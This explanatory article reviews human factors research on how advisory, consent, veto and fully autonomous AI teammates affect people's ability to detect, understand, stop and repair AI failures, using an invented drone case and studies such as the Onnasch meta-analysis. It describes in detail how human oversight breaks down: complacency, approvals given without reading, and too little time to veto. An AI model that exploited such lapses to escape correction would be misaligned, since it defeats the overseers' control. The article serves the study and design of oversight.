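# How human operators' ability to recover from AI teammate failures changes with the level of AI autonomy

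## What recovery from an AI teammate's failure involves

An AI teammate is an AI system that has its own role in shared work and whose actions other team members depend on. When it makes a mistake, a person may have to notice the mistake, understand it, stop it and repair the damage. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined since the 1970s how well people take over when a machine fails. Recovery depends in large part on the level of autonomy, meaning how much the AI decides and does before a person next takes part.

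### One mistake at four levels of autonomy

In a hypothetical case, a team of three flies a camera drone. An AI pilot steers, a human navigator supplies the list of places to photograph, and a human photographer works the camera. The next target is a bridge, but the AI pilot confuses the bridge's entry in the list with that of a dam 20 kilometres to the north and picks a course for the dam. That course crosses airspace the team may not enter.

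At the advisory level, the AI suggests actions and people carry them out. Suppose a navigator is flying a drone by hand and the AI wrongly suggests a turn north. If the navigator checks the suggestion and ignores it, there is nothing to stop or undo. A navigator who follows it will go the wrong way but still has the controls and can steer back.

At the consent step, the AI acts only after a person approves. The AI pilot prepares the turn, and the drone holds its present course until the navigator presses a button. If the navigator is not paying attention, the team loses only some time. The risk is that a navigator who has approved forty correct turns may approve the forty-first without reading it.

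Under veto, the AI acts unless a person stops it. The screen shows the planned turn and counts down ten seconds. The navigator has the same choice as before, except that doing nothing now sends the drone north. A navigator who is on the radio for those ten seconds can only correct the turn later.

With full autonomy, the AI acts without asking. The drone turns, and the navigator may notice on the map, or the photographer may find a dam in the picture where a bridge should be. They can still order the AI pilot back, or take over by hand if the designers gave them a way, but the drone has already used the fuel and flown through the forbidden airspace.

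The AI pilot's error is identical in all four versions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may be unable to take over but can still pause the agent and request changes.

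Records of real failures support this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how much the agent completes between points of user involvement, and not only on the underlying model. They use two bands rather than the four steps, and the high band includes cases where the user merely approves proposals, so it doesn't separate consent, veto and full autonomy. Many older experiments draw finer distinctions, using a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Consent is level 5, veto is level 6, and levels 7 to 10 run from acting first and reporting afterwards to ignoring the human altogether.

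### Teammates and conventional automation

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes autonomous systems from conventional automation. Conventional automation does a narrow job within limits its designers fixed in advance, while an autonomous system can respond to situations nobody programmed and has some authority to direct its own actions. Lyons and colleagues expect a pilot to readily accept an autopilot, which holds a set heading and is easy to check. They expect the same pilot to strongly resist flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, even though the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. They acknowledge that the distinction is partly "in the eye of the human beholder", since both kinds of machine run on algorithms.

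The difference affects how an operator can detect a failure. When an autopilot drifts off its heading, the operator can see that the actual heading no longer matches the set one. In the drone case, the AI pilot flies a perfect course to the dam and every instrument reads normal, so the navigator can catch the mistake only by comparing the course with what the team wants.

Definitions of an AI teammate usually require more than technical capability. McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* lists interdependent work toward a common goal, a unique role on the team and a significant degree of agency. A system that only makes suggestions barely meets these criteria, but it belongs in the comparison because it provides the low end of autonomy against which to judge the other levels.

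The term "full autonomy" also needs care because it fits a function better than a whole machine. Cooke points out in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that most systems mix functions at different levels of autonomy. The drone might choose its own route and still need permission to descend.

### From stages and levels to degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over any of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an infusion pump. Within each stage the machine can do more or less of the work, and these are the levels. For the drone they could look like this:

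| Stage | A lower level | A higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Marks possible landmarks on the full camera image | Shows only the landmarks it has selected |
| Analysing it | Lists what each landmark could be | Gives a single identification |
| Choosing an action | Offers several routes | Settles on one route |
| Carrying it out | Holds the heading while a person controls speed and height | Flies the whole leg |

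The level of autonomy can differ from one stage to the next. A hospital can leave the diagnosis entirely to a machine and the treatment entirely to a doctor. Advisory, consent, veto and full autonomy are mostly levels of autonomy at the third stage and in the handover to the fourth. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) also places levels of autonomy there, describing them as varying amounts of responsibility that agents receive in decision-making.

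Experimenters combine stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when a machine works at a higher level within a stage or takes over a later stage. Suppose four digits give a system's level at each stage, with 0 meaning that people do the work by hand. A system at (2, 2, 1, 0) has a higher degree of automation than one at (2, 1, 1, 0) because it does more of the analysis and the two are equal at every other stage. A system at (2, 2, 2, 0) has a higher degree than one at (2, 2, 0, 0) because it also takes over a later stage.

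An AI teammate rated (2, 3, 0, 0) does more of the analysis than one rated (2, 1, 1, 0), but the second helps choose the action, so neither ranks above the other. Adding the digits to get 5 and 4 doesn't rank them, because the digits only record order and nobody has established how to weigh analysis against choosing an action.

Degree of automation therefore only ranks systems, and the gap between the first and second systems may be far larger than the gap between the second and third. An experiment can show that people recover worse with one system than with another, but not how much recovery worsens per unit of automation, because there is no unit. The third-ranked system in one laboratory also may not have the same degree of automation as the third-ranked system in another.

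Some researchers reject such schemes outright. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records their complaints that the schemes lack scientific grounding, fix the division of labour, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley have replied that levels give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning and can change during the work. This answers the second complaint but is a weaker answer to the third, because a person who takes back a stage of the work does not automatically know what the machine was doing in it.

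Adaptive autonomy is a level of autonomy that changes during the work, by rule or by request. The National Academies call it "adaptive" when the system sets the level and "adaptable" when the human operator does.

### The four parts of recovery

Recovery begins when the navigator sees the drone heading north and senses that something is wrong. The navigator then has to work out why, which is hard because the AI pilot may have mixed up two targets or may be flying around a storm, and a wrong guess could cancel a sensible detour. Next, someone has to stop the AI or take over from it. The last step is to repair the effects of the failure, which here means bringing the drone back, photographing the bridge while there is still light, and reporting the airspace violation.

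Noticing and understanding a failure both depend on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what will probably happen next. A person who no longer follows the task closely enough to take it over is out of the loop. The National Academies glossary describes people in this state as slower to detect a problem and slower to understand it once they have. Attention, feedback and loss of practice all contribute to being out of the loop. In a related pattern called the lumberjack effect, more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

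Noticing, understanding and stopping share a deadline if they are to prevent the harm:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time until the harm

Suppose the navigator needs four seconds to look up from the radio, five to find the bridge in the list and two to reach the button. The total is eleven seconds, which is too long for a ten-second veto. Research on automated driving can measure the time available exactly. For example, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* grades each failure by how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Some systems work too fast, or handle too much, for a person to intervene in time. The National Academies glossary calls this "on-the-loop control", in which nobody expects a person to step in before an error, although someone may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

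It helps to know which part of the recovery broke down. Wang and colleagues began with broader categories and split them when incidents differed in what the user could have done. Their categories therefore separate cases in which no one intervened in time from cases in which the intervention or the handover itself failed. An earlier warning might have saved the navigator who was on the radio, but it would not help one who presses the stop button in time when the drone fails to respond.

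### Three kinds of failure

Studies of "automation failure" often test quite different events under that name. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have said too little about the concept, leaving it unclear which failures are suitable for testing predictions of human performance. For recovery, the most useful way to distinguish failures is by what the AI does after it fails.

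An AI teammate may stop working altogether. If an AI pilot shuts down, for example, the navigator has to fly. This kind of failure tends to be easy to notice, so recovery depends mostly on whether the person still understands the situation and can do the job.

The AI may give wrong advice, such as the proposed turn north, and the person then has to doubt a suggestion that looks like all the good ones before it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared wrong advice with a loss of support. Their participants ran a simulated process-control task with a decision aid that performed perfectly for several trials, then vanished for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. People who lost the aid mainly took longer, and their diagnoses became somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. An experiment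 that only switches the AI off may therefore make recovery look easier than it is.

However, people do catch some bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants complied with a decision aid on 75.3% of trials when it recommended the right manoeuvre and on 56.6% when it recommended the worse one.

The AI may instead keep acting wrongly. Because the AI pilot is still running, answering messages and flying to the dam, the team cannot simply fill in for it. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues with a simulated drone team much like the invented one. A hidden confederate of the researchers played the AI pilot, a method known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. When a display failed, the two human teammates worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, teams could recover only by continuing to press it to carry out the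 request, and many gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph.

Wrong advice and wrong action can both be silent failures, which produce no alarm, failed check or other visible sign. Failures also differ in where the fault originates. Skraaning and Jamieson call a failure "systemic" when the automation works as designed but receives bad data from a broken part elsewhere in the system. If a faulty position sensor had sent the drone north, switching off the AI pilot would leave the navigator flying by the same faulty sensor.

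### Actual and perceived control

Actual control is what a person can notice, stop and undo, and it is measured by outcomes. Perceived control is how much control a person feels or reports having. The two can differ in the drone case. Under veto, the navigator has a large stop button and may feel in control, even if ten seconds is never enough to check a target. A navigator who must approve every turn may feel little control but still be able to prevent every wrong turn.

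Researchers measure actual control in several ways. Failure detection is the share of failures that people notice. Time to respond is the time between the start of a failure and the first corrective action, such as turning the steering wheel. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task by hand after the automation stops doing it.

The last of these measures covers different kinds of failure in different experiments. In some, the automation breaks down completely and people do the whole task from then on. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) simulated air traffic control and measured how fast participants resolved a conflict between aircraft after the automation failed to resolve it. Participants were faster with the lower degree of automation. That result concerns a single missed action.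 It may not apply to a total breakdown, and is even less likely to apply to automation that keeps acting wrongly. None of the three measures covers repair, so a team could score well on all of them and still have no way to undo what the AI did.

Researchers measure perceived control by asking people on a questionnaire how much control they felt they had. A navigator who never noticed the countdown can honestly report a high level of control.

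## Why more autonomy is expected to make recovery harder

Even a skilled and conscientious navigator can miss the countdown for vetoing an AI's action. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) attributes such lapses to the tasks that automation leaves to people. Designers of industrial plants and cockpits automated whatever they could, partly because they thought operators were unreliable. Operators were left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that only someone who is already controlling the process can do this well, but automation has taken that work away from operators.

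*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extended the argument to AI. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that as a system's automation increases and becomes more reliable, its human overseers become less likely to know critical information and be able to take over. More automation can mean automating more functions or longer sequences of tasks, using automation for longer periods, or using a higher level of automation.

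The conundrum therefore concerns reliability as well as autonomy. The two often rise together, because people hand more work to machines that have proved reliable, but either can rise without the other. A navigator may watch an advisory AI that is right 999 times in 1,000 less closely than a fully autonomous one that often makes mistakes. Making an AI more reliable could make people worse at recovering from its failures, even if its level of autonomy stayed the same.

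Some of the evidence for these claims comes from accidents. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. This count leaves out flights on which pilots recovered, so it can suggest causes but can't show how often they lead to accidents.

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

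Suppose the navigator needs five seconds to check each planned turn. Checking 1,000 turns then takes about 83 minutes. If 20 of the turns are wrong, the navigator spends about four minutes checking for each error found. If only two are wrong, that rises to about 42 minutes. A busy person has good reason to check less as the AI improves, and will then miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Researchers call this failure to monitor a usually reliable system "complacency".

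Autonomy adds to the problem by removing prompts to check the AI pilot's plan. When the AI pilot must ask for consent, each request shows the navigator the plan, even if the navigator barely reads it. With full autonomy, the navigator has to remember to check it.

Bainbridge cites experiments on sustained attention from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms have to do the basic monitoring instead, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm system breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

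Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If one of the drone's motors is weakening, an AI pilot will keep the drone level until it can no longer compensate. A person flying by hand might have felt the controls change much earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually, even though engineers often count gradual decline as a human strength.

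Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's reasoning as it works if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. That might be enough in the drone case, since a navigator who couldn't recalculate the route could still see that it ends at a dam. But it wouldn't reveal an error in a fuel calculation that only the AI pilot had made.

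### Losing track of the task

An operator who notices that something is wrong must still work out what it is. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a process by hand keep in mind the current readings, what they have decided, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do next. This understanding takes time to build, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who has to take over from a machine immediately must start without it.

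Endsley attributes the loss of situation awareness to poor displays, lapses in monitoring and reduced mental engagement. Learning systems add a difficulty that the plants of 1983 did not have. Their developers may not know which features of a situation an AI relies on, and its behaviour can change as it learns or after an update. A navigator who learned in March how the AI pilot behaves could have outdated expectations of it by June.

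Less engagement is expected to make recovery harder because people remember and understand information better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. Wickens (2021) described the effect in a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, as "if you don't act, you can't remember". To choose a turn, the navigator has to find the next target, compare it with the drone's position and reject other routes. Those steps leave the navigator with a memory of where the drone is going and why. Approving a finished plan requires few of them, and full autonomy requires none.

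Wickens separates this cause from a lack of transparency, which means that people can't see what the automation is doing and why. A better display could help people who lose track because they can't see the AI's reasons or data, and the team wouldn't have to give up any automation. But if people lose track because they no longer choose, someone has to give them choices back, and the team loses some of the benefit of automating. Wickens also cautions that the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect found a weak, though statistically significant, link between more automation and lower awareness, and that a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

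### Loss of skill

A person who notices and understands a failure may still handle it badly. Bainbridge describes how an experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over like a novice. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction. Takeovers probably require more skill than normal running, too, because something has already gone wrong.

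Knowledge fades in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

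Complacency can develop within an hour, but skills take longer to fade, so a short laboratory session can hardly test for skill loss. Evidence has to come from people who regularly use automation at work.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of these doctors' work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. They left out the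 first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction.

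The decline may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme that winter, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the decline. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

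Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, compared with 22.4% of those done without it in the same months and 28.4% of those done before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it. The same pattern would appear if a heavier workload had lowered detection in all examinations and AI had made up part of the loss.

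The doctors also probably did not lose skill in the strict sense. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue, when ruling out other changes over time, that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be closer to complacency carried over from one day to the next, and it might pass quickly.

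A Norwegian trial fits that reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. That last rate was not significantly different from their starting rate, although a change in the mix of patients may have affected the comparison. The trial detected no lasting gain or loss of skill in either group.

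Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The trials also measured different things, because the Norwegian one didn't count small growths. And the experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied on AI too little to be harmed by losing it, since it never improved their detection rate.

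In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors whose AI reliably spots growths may practise spotting less and put the effort into inspecting more of the bowel wall or judging what they find. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their Polish study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists that study as the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling that its search found.

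The Polish result supports at most a narrow conclusion about AI teammates. The system only marked the screen, so it was advisory, and the study compared its presence with its absence. If the effect is real, even the lowest level of autonomy can weaken unaided work. Neither trial addressed whether higher levels weaken it more.

### Too little time

These causes add up because the operator must notice the failure, understand it and act, all before the harm takes effect. A simple model with invented times illustrates this.

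Suppose the AI pilot turns north on its own and the forbidden airspace is 90 seconds away. A navigator who has been following the flight takes 5 seconds to notice, 10 to understand and 5 to act, so they correct the course after 20 seconds and the drone stays out of the forbidden airspace. A navigator who is out of the loop takes 60 seconds to notice because of complacency, 40 to understand because they didn't choose the route, and 10 to act because they are out of practice. They correct the course after 110 seconds, 20 seconds after the drone has entered the forbidden airspace.

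An alarm that cut the noticing time to 5 seconds would reduce the total to 55 seconds and save this flight. If the boundary were only 40 seconds away, the alarm would not be enough, because understanding and acting alone take 50 seconds.

More autonomy also leaves the navigator less time to recover from a failure, even though a less involved navigator needs longer. If the AI must get consent, its plan can't cause harm until someone approves it. With full autonomy, the time available to prevent harm starts running out as soon as the AI acts.

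The model is too strict in one respect, since people can sometimes stop a machine before they understand what it is doing. If the navigator can order the drone to hover, noticing and acting take 70 seconds, and the navigator can work out the cause afterwards. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes processes that can be shut down with little loss from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone must stabilise. For failures that unfold within a few seconds without warning, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that engineers should not build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

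### The argument that autonomy frees attention

Autonomy could still help recovery. A navigator who isn't steering has time to study the map, and may notice the dam sooner than one who is busy keeping the drone level. Manual control doesn't guarantee good monitoring either. Bainbridge concedes that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for control but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the rest. Partial automation can also leave people with more work than either manual control or full automation. In one experiment Bainbridge mentions, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

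Endsley accepts part of this argument. Drivers using an autopilot can look around more, so their awareness may be better at some moments and worse when they become complacent or disengaged. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving.

The 46% measures how aware drivers feel. Endsley's own meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their situation awareness correlate very poorly with objective tests of it. A driver who can't tell when their awareness is low won't know when to look back at the road.

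More variable awareness can help or hurt recovery, depending on how much time is available. For example, one navigator might always need 60 seconds to recover, while another needs 20 seconds half the time and 100 seconds the other half. Both average 60 seconds. If they have 90 seconds, the first always recovers in time and the second does so half the time. If they have only 40 seconds, the first never recovers in time, but the second still does half the time.

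The effect of automation on oversight depends partly on what people do with the attention it frees. The National Academies describe a "multitasking effect": organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else, and people with competing tasks are more likely to disengage from overseeing the automation. This argument is strong in workplaces where people take on several new duties for each one the AI takes over. It is weaker where supervising the AI is the person's main job and they have the information to do it, although the half-hour limit on attention would still apply.

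### Worse recovery and more harm

Suppose autonomy does make recovery harder. It doesn't follow that a more autonomous AI does more harm, because it may also fail less often. A second simple model, again only an illustration, keeps the two apart:

unrecovered failures = number of tasks × failure rate × share of failures not recovered

If an AI fails at 2% of 1,000 tasks and people recover from 80% of those 20 failures, 4 remain. If a more autonomous version fails just as often but people recover from only 30% of its failures, 14 remain. The more autonomous version would have to fail at only about 0.57% of tasks to leave 4, because 4 ÷ (1,000 × 0.7) ≈ 0.0057.

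| System | Failure rate | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Share recovered | Unrecovered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less autonomous | 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| More autonomous, equally reliable | 2% | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| More autonomous, at break-even | 0.57% | 5.7 | 30% | 4 |
| More autonomous, more reliable still | 0.3% | 3 | 30% | 2.1 |

The more autonomous system has to be 3.5 times as reliable as the less autonomous one to do no more harm overall. In the last row, it does less harm even though people recover from a much smaller share of its failures. An experiment that measured only the share recovered would rank it below the less autonomous system, and one that measured only the failure rate would leave out the extra harm from worse recovery.

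The automation conundrum complicates this calculation, because greater reliability may reduce the share of failures that people recover from. Suppose that recovery drops from 30% to 10% as failures become rarer. The break-even failure rate then falls from 0.57% to about 0.44%. It cannot fall below 0.4%, because that rate would leave only 4 failures even if people recovered from none. In this model, an AI that fails less often than that comes out ahead however poor its supervisors become.

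That conclusion assumes that all unrecovered failures are equally bad. An AI that acts alone may get further before anyone intervenes, and if each unrecovered failure does twice the damage as a result, the break-even failure rate at 30% recovery halves to about 0.29%. A team that no longer has to approve each flight might also send the drone on 5,000 tasks instead of 1,000. At the 0.57% failure rate, it would then have about 20 unrecovered failures instead of 4, so total harm would be five times as great even though harm per task stayed the same.

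## Laboratory comparisons of low and high automation

In most tests of the lumberjack effect, researchers train people to do a task by hand, give them automation that works reliably for a while, and then make it fail without warning. Each group gets a different degree of automation but faces the same faults, so the researchers can compare how well the groups cope. Some experiments add a group that works by hand throughout, to show how hard the task is without help.

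Researchers also have to decide what counts as coping with a failure. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants tracked other vessels from a simulated submarine, with automation that either recommended actions or carried them out. The experimenters separately measured whether participants detected a failure and how well they worked by hand afterwards. An experiment that switches the automation off and tells participants so can measure only how well they work by hand.

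### Why the first failure matters most

People behave differently once they have seen the automation fail. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an automated aid named the fault, and the students could check this diagnosis against the system's readings before confirming it.

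The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. All the students then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 accepted that last diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail. The researchers had warned everyone that the aid could make mistakes, so experiencing a mistake had an effect that the warning alone did not.

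Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who also saw an early mistake lost trust in the aid and took most of the session to regain it. Their checking did not decline over the session, and they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early mistake.

The first failure in an experiment is therefore the best laboratory approximation of a rare failure at work. Operators of a reliable system may go months without seeing it fail, so a student who has seen three failures in an hour represents them poorly.

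The drawback is that each person has only one first failure. Another experiment in the same paper by Manzey and colleagues had 14 students in each group. If 5 people in one group missed a failure, at least 12 in another would have to miss it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples (with 11, p = .054). An experiment of this size would probably detect no difference even if one group were twice as likely as another to miss the failure.

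Researchers can collect more data by inserting more failures, but they then mostly study people who are expecting the next one.

### Experiments with breakdowns and wrong advice

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people made navigation decisions when an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice, stopped working. They compared unaided work with four levels of help that closely match advisory, consent, veto and full autonomy. Participants took longer to decide after the system failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness.

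Manzey and colleagues reported the greatest loss in the group whose system acted only with the operator's consent, so the delay did not simply grow with each increase in automation.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied the effects of wrong advice in an experiment with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, so the pilots had to work out where the ice was. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the ice's location, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do. The displays simulated a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing to measure in real time how ice affects an aircraft's performance and control.

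Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who used them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display. Pilots followed wrong recommendations even though they could feel that the aircraft's motion didn't match them. The experiment varied accuracy within each pilot's 20 approaches, which produced more data than a single failure would have but made the later failures less surprising.

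Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with a simulated military command task. According to Manzey and colleagues, wrong advice reduced decision accuracy most when the aid recommended one option as the best.

#### Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids

Manzey and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in one experiment, again with the simulated space capsule. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups. One group worked by hand, another had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the actions needed. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed them, which makes it a consent system.

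Every student practised for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were available only in the middle three blocks, so everyone worked by hand in the first and fifth. In the fourth block, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis for a seventh fault.

| | By hand | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Acts once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
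| Correct diagnoses while the aids worked | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Mean time to identify a fault with the aid | – | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Mean time oxygen was out of range with the aid | – | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who misdiagnosed the seventh fault | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen in block 5 compared with block 1 | better | better | better | slightly worse |

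The aid that acted gave the best routine performance, as the lumberjack effect predicts. It was also the only aid whose users did not get better at controlling the oxygen by hand. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this difference "weak". The difference was significant when they compared that group with the other two aided groups combined. The students' ability to diagnose faults by hand did not suffer in any group.

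Missed practice could explain the result just as well as being out of the loop. In the middle blocks, students with the two less automated aids had to stabilise the oxygen themselves during each repair, at least 18 times in all, while students whose aid acted for them had no such practice. Missing it would matter a great deal to a beginner but perhaps much less to an operator who had already mastered the task, at least until their skills began to fade.

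The wrong diagnosis affected all three aided groups, and the differences between them were not significant. This is weak evidence that the degree of automation made no difference, because with 14 people in each group the study could have detected only an enormous difference. There is also reason to expect little difference, since all three aids made the same mistake in the diagnosis, whereas Sarter and Schroeder's command display added a wrong instruction to the wrong information.

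Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in. They tested this in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation and asking what people had just seen. Of the five students there who opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly.

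A consent step that requires the navigator to open the map before approving a turn could fail in the same way. The log would record a completed check, but the drone would still fly to the dam.

#### A veto system that helped

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) got a contrary result with an earlier version of the space-capsule task. They compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had used the veto system did better by hand after it failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses.

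The veto system always waited for a fixed period before acting, and users couldn't shorten the wait by approving quickly, so checking didn't delay them. In Manzey and colleagues' consent system, a quick click saved time, and students clicked sooner. Whether users can save time by approving quickly may matter as much as the system's level of autonomy. However, Manzey and colleagues caution that the difference in time pressure and strong practice effects make the veto result hard to interpret.

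### Pooling 18 experiments

Individual experiments were small and their results disagreed, so Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, which is the main quantitative evidence for the lumberjack effect. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, though they dispute how far the effect extends to professional operators.

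A conventional meta-analysis averages effect sizes, but the original papers rarely reported them in a usable form. The experiments also had no common scale for automation. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then from worst to best performance. Conditions that did not differ significantly in performance got the same performance rank.

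They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions in turn. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition has the better performance and discordant if it has the worse:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance)

A tau of +1 means performance always improves with more automation, −1 means it always gets worse, and 0 means there is no overall trend.

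Manzey and colleagues' study of three aids illustrates how tau is calculated. After the aids were removed, students who had used the diagnosis-only and recommending aids performed equally well, and students whose aid had acted for them did worse than both. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, but one pair is tied in performance and the other two are discordant, meaning that more automation went with worse performance. Tau is therefore −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −.82, which matches the value in the meta-analysis.

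Tau measures the direction and consistency of differences but not their size. Manzey and colleagues described their effect as weak, yet it produced a tau close to the minimum. With only two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a barely significant difference counts as much as a very large one. The method can also treat a real difference as a tie because a small experiment failed to detect it.

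Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −.24 |

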